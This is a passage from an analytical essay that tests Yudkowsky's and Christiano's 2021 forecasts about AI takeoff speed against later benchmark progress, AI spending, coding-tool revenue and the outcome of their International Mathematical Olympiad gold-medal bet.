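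In the same exchange, someone quoted Scott Alexander's summary that Go programs went in six months from never having beaten a professional on equal terms to beating Lee. The critic accepted this as accurate but pointed out that it skipped the years when programs matched strong amateurs. Both descriptions are correct and differ only in where they start.

The table adds two cases from mathematics. Christiano proposed the first in 2021, when he suggested forecasting how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. In 2022 Google reported that its language model Minerva had matched the national average on Poland's school-leaving mathematics exam. Three years later, two AI systems reached the IMO's gold-medal standard.

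| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | beginner (before 1987) | best human (2017) | over 30 years |
| Go | 5 dan amateur (2011 or 2012) | best human (2017) | 5 to 6 years |
| Go | first even win over a professional (October 2015) | win over Ke Jie (May 2017) | 19 months |
| Chess | master (1983) | world champion (1997) | 14 years |
| School mathematics | average school-leaver (2022) | Olympiad gold (2025) | 3 years |
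| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% solved (July 2025) | about 98% solved (September 2026) | 14 months |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned to be very hard for AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch corrected the set between the two scores and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The rise is also a poor example of crossing the human range, because the problems come from many specialities, nobody has measured how the best mathematicians would do on all of them, and a system that could solve even 5% was already well beyond most people.

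Even so, Yudkowsky's forecast looks right for these tasks, though they are not a random sample. Self-driving cars, which Christiano named in 2021 as an example of a "long slog", have taken far longer than either case from mathematics.

The forecast also does little to separate the two views. Christiano immediately replied that he expected such passages to take "years rather than decades", which fits a three-year climb from school exams to an Olympiad gold. Yudkowsky worried in advance that somebody would collect the data, that he would say the times were shortening as he had predicted, and that Christiano would say they were shortening on trend. A passage of a few weeks in a heavily funded task would have favoured Yudkowsky's view, but none of the cases above was that fast.

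### Smooth progress in a crowded field

Christiano's plainest forecast, in the comments on one of the logs, was that "the performance of AI systems will grow relatively continuously and predictably". He was talking about AI as a heavily funded industry.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score, is one way to check this. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress has been steady since it sped up.

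The formula for years ahead of trend shows how much this change amounts to. If progress suddenly becomes $s$ times as fast and stays that way, then after $t$ years the field is ahead of its old trend by

$$(s - 1)\,t \text{ years}$$

With $s = 1.9$ and almost two and a half years since April 2024, the lead is about two years. At this pace, it would take eleven years from April 2024 for the lead to reach the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, and no single model would have made a large jump. By this measure, progress in AI as a whole has been far smoother than progress in Go was between 2015 and 2017.

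METR, a research group that tests AI systems, also finds that progress has sped up. It rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and measures the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used a stricter version of METR's measure and put the doubling time at a little over four months. Both doubling times are shorter than the long-run figure, but the size of the change is uncertain.

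A change of slope does not by itself count against Christiano, because he expected one eventually. In September 2021 he described a crossing point at which AI starts to contribute as much to AI research as people do, and he expected the rate of progress to change fairly quickly there. AI might double its output once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three. But the change in 2024 came too early to be this crossing point. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company adopted before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026.

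The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that GPT-3's successors would need a big change of architecture before they seemed to understand what was going on. Christiano expected larger models to be enough, perhaps with a different training objective. Reasoning models kept the transformer and changed the training objective, which is closer to what Christiano described. But he did not predict that progress would nearly double in speed, and a forecast that extended the 2023 trend would have been about two years behind by 2026. This counts modestly against the claim that progress would be predictable, though not against the claim that it would be continuous.

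The index is a weak test for two reasons. It averages many benchmarks, so a sudden gain on one of them hardly shows. It also plots scores over time, and because spending on AI rose steeply after 2023, scores could rise faster even if the return on effort stayed the same. Christiano said in 2021 that he would take a big break in the relation between a model's size and its performance as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and Cotra thought such breaks were more informative than breaks over time.

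This record is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view. He said he would not necessarily predict a break in a benchmark that already had two years of trend behind it. The smoothness of the index since 2024 therefore counts only slightly in favor of Christiano, who predicted it more firmly.

### Spending and revenue

Yudkowsky and Christiano were more specific about money. On 21 September 2021 they compared guesses about how much people would spend on building AGI, hiding some of the numbers to avoid influencing each other. Yudkowsky wrote that he would start to be surprised if AGI took more investment than one of TSMC's chip factories. Christiano could imagine Google spending $100 billion to train one model, and he put the cost of the whole project, including chips and data centres, at around $10 trillion.

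Yudkowsky then said that once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an observer should start to think that this was "looking at least a little like the Paulverse rather than the Eliezerverse", meaning the world Christiano expected rather than the one Yudkowsky did. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence would favour Christiano by perhaps twenty to one. A week earlier, Christiano had said that people "jumping from $100B of R&D ever to $1T in a single year" would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

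Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That averages about $180 billion a company. Not all of it is for AI, and much of the AI computing is for customers, but less than a third of that average would pass Yudkowsky's $50 billion. The marker is less clearly passed if "project" means training a single model, since no company has reported a training run that cost close to that much.

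Christiano's marker has not been met. His example multiplies the historical total of spending on AI research by eleven. Even if every dollar of these budgets counted as AI research and nobody had spent anything before 2025, spending $725 billion on top of $410 billion would multiply that total by only 2.8. The true ratio is lower because companies had spent heavily in earlier years. Investment has grown in large but successive steps, as he expected.

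Of the four predictions, the one about spending gives the clearest evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky had said that, on his own model, Christiano's forecast of trillions of dollars was "pretty darn prohibited." Annual spending has not yet reached trillions, but it is much closer to that than to the price of a chip factory. The spending does not affect Yudkowsky's fallback argument that the dangerous system could still come from a poorly funded part of a rich field.

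Revenue has followed Christiano's forecast less well. In 2021 OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable when it appeared, while Christiano thought it was still not useful. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year, "doubling every year thereafter". He added that Yudkowsky ought to be surprised each time something so boring happened.

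Revenue from AI coding tools grew much faster than doubling every year, which would have taken it from $10 million in early 2022 to $160 million by early 2026. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached revenue of $1 billion a year six months after its general release. In February 2026 it put the figure above $2.5 billion. Growing from $10 million to that level in four years means doubling about every six months, and the figure covers only one product in a market with several large competitors.

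Anthropic as a whole also grew faster than its managers had planned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eighty times in the first quarter of 2026, which means they roughly tripled in that quarter (Clubic, 2026, *It surprised us*). The company had planned for growth of ten times a year. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by the end of July.

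Yudkowsky had come close to betting on this. He said that if he were to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex. He also suggested a bet in which Christiano would take his own forecast for Codex and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else but that". Yudkowsky would have won easily on those terms. Christiano declined because he thought a fair bet had to be on whether the result would be over or under some number. He claimed that he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky by big jumps in value, but he made no such claim about a product that failed.

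Yudkowsky deserves limited credit for this, because he also said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years. His expectations were so broad that almost no outcome would have counted much against them. The revenue also followed earlier products. Programmers had been paying for AI assistants since 2022, and Claude Code arrived after several years of weaker tools. Christiano had said that if a world-ending system could appear without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should appear that way too, and none has. His guess about the growth rate was badly wrong, but he was roughly right that a product would improve through useful intermediate versions.

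Christiano also said that one sign he was living in Yudkowsky's world would be AI that looks very smart but doesn't add much value. There is some evidence of this in programming. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This gap could close as companies adapt. AI revenue of tens of billions of dollars is also hard to reconcile with AI that adds little value, unless customers are paying mainly because they expect future benefits.

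One of Christiano's financial forecasts tested his claim that competition wears down a leader's advantage. Yudkowsky had asked how Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, could charge about ten times what they cost to make, since this seemed a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much until recently and would not last. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, though he admitted losing the same bet the year before. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) shows no sign that the company is losing its lead. Sales do not measure the markup directly, but Nvidia is still ahead after five years of enormous investment by rivals, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a company can keep its lead despite competitors with billions to spend.

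### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano's one formal bet came out of a discussion in November 2021. Yudkowsky first named several things he thought likelier if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. Christiano did not expect programmers to earn that much either. They then looked for something Yudkowsky thought likelier than Christiano did, and settled on AI winning a gold medal at the IMO.

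The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems that require full proofs. Metaculus users put the chance of an AI meeting the "IMO Grand Challenge", a proposed test based on the contest, by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. He also said he would not be surprised by a run of shocking results in theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. An AI first reached gold in 2025.

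Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his probability as below 8%, and Yudkowsky's as above 16%, that an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the challenge's time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, for which Yudkowsky gave no number. Christiano defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, except when problem 3 was likely to be harder for a machine.

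Christiano proposed to score the result in bits, where one bit means that the evidence favours one forecaster over the other by two to one. A gold medal would give Yudkowsky the credit on the left, and the absence of one would give Christiano the credit on the right:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

The credit is lopsided because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano at first wrote that someone who had trusted the two equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader thought this was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and would have changed the weights by about 5%. Christiano moved the sentence to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

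In July 2024 DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six problems, earning 28 points, one short of gold. Even with one more point, the result would not have met the terms, because people had to translate the problems into formal language first and some solutions took up to three days, as noted by Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. Christiano had said beforehand that a silver medal would not change his mind.

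The 2024 result nearly went against Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem, though. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. But under his definition, problem 3 was the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and DeepMind's systems did not solve problem 3. He had suspected that some problems people found very hard would be easy for machines.

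Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted his judging criteria on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal system. It had to solve enough problems within the contest's time limits, with no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected.

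In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the IMO. Davies (2025) reports that only Google had entered and that the IMO confirmed its result, while OpenAI graded its own model and published before any official verification. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the company as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. DeepMind's model also worked without tools and within the time limit. A comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that the market resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed it, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

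Both systems solved the same five problems and failed on problem 6, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's definition because it was a combinatorics problem. The event he had given a 4% chance therefore did not happen in any of the four contests.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals are weak evidence of progress. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Five solutions were just enough for gold, so a slightly harder exam might have left Christiano the winner. In 2022 he had similarly warned that whether a machine won a medal would depend heavily on which kinds of problem came up, and that four contests gave it four chances at a favourable exam.

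It is clearer who won the bet than how far it separates the two views. In 2022 Christiano said a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, a little more than the factor of two (one bit) he was staking. But he said the bet bore little on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was almost no trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods.

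The way the gold was won complicates this reasoning. Christiano had mainly worried that a specialised theorem prover would get an easy exam paper. The winners were instead language models, built in the most heavily funded part of AI. DeepMind went from custom systems and formal proofs in 2024 to a single model that wrote ordinary proofs in 2025. This fits both Christiano's belief that a method good for general problem-solving will prove useful in many areas and Yudkowsky's belief that a single advance can make AI capable in many domains at once.

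Both men were also too pessimistic about the date. Yudkowsky gave gold only a 16% chance. Christiano wrote under his post that most people working in deep learning were probably on Yudkowsky's side and would go higher than 16%, and one reader put the chance at 30%. The prediction market's early price, on thin trading, was between 40% and 58%. The result favours people who expected AI to get good at mathematics soon, but whether it would do so in a jump is a separate question.
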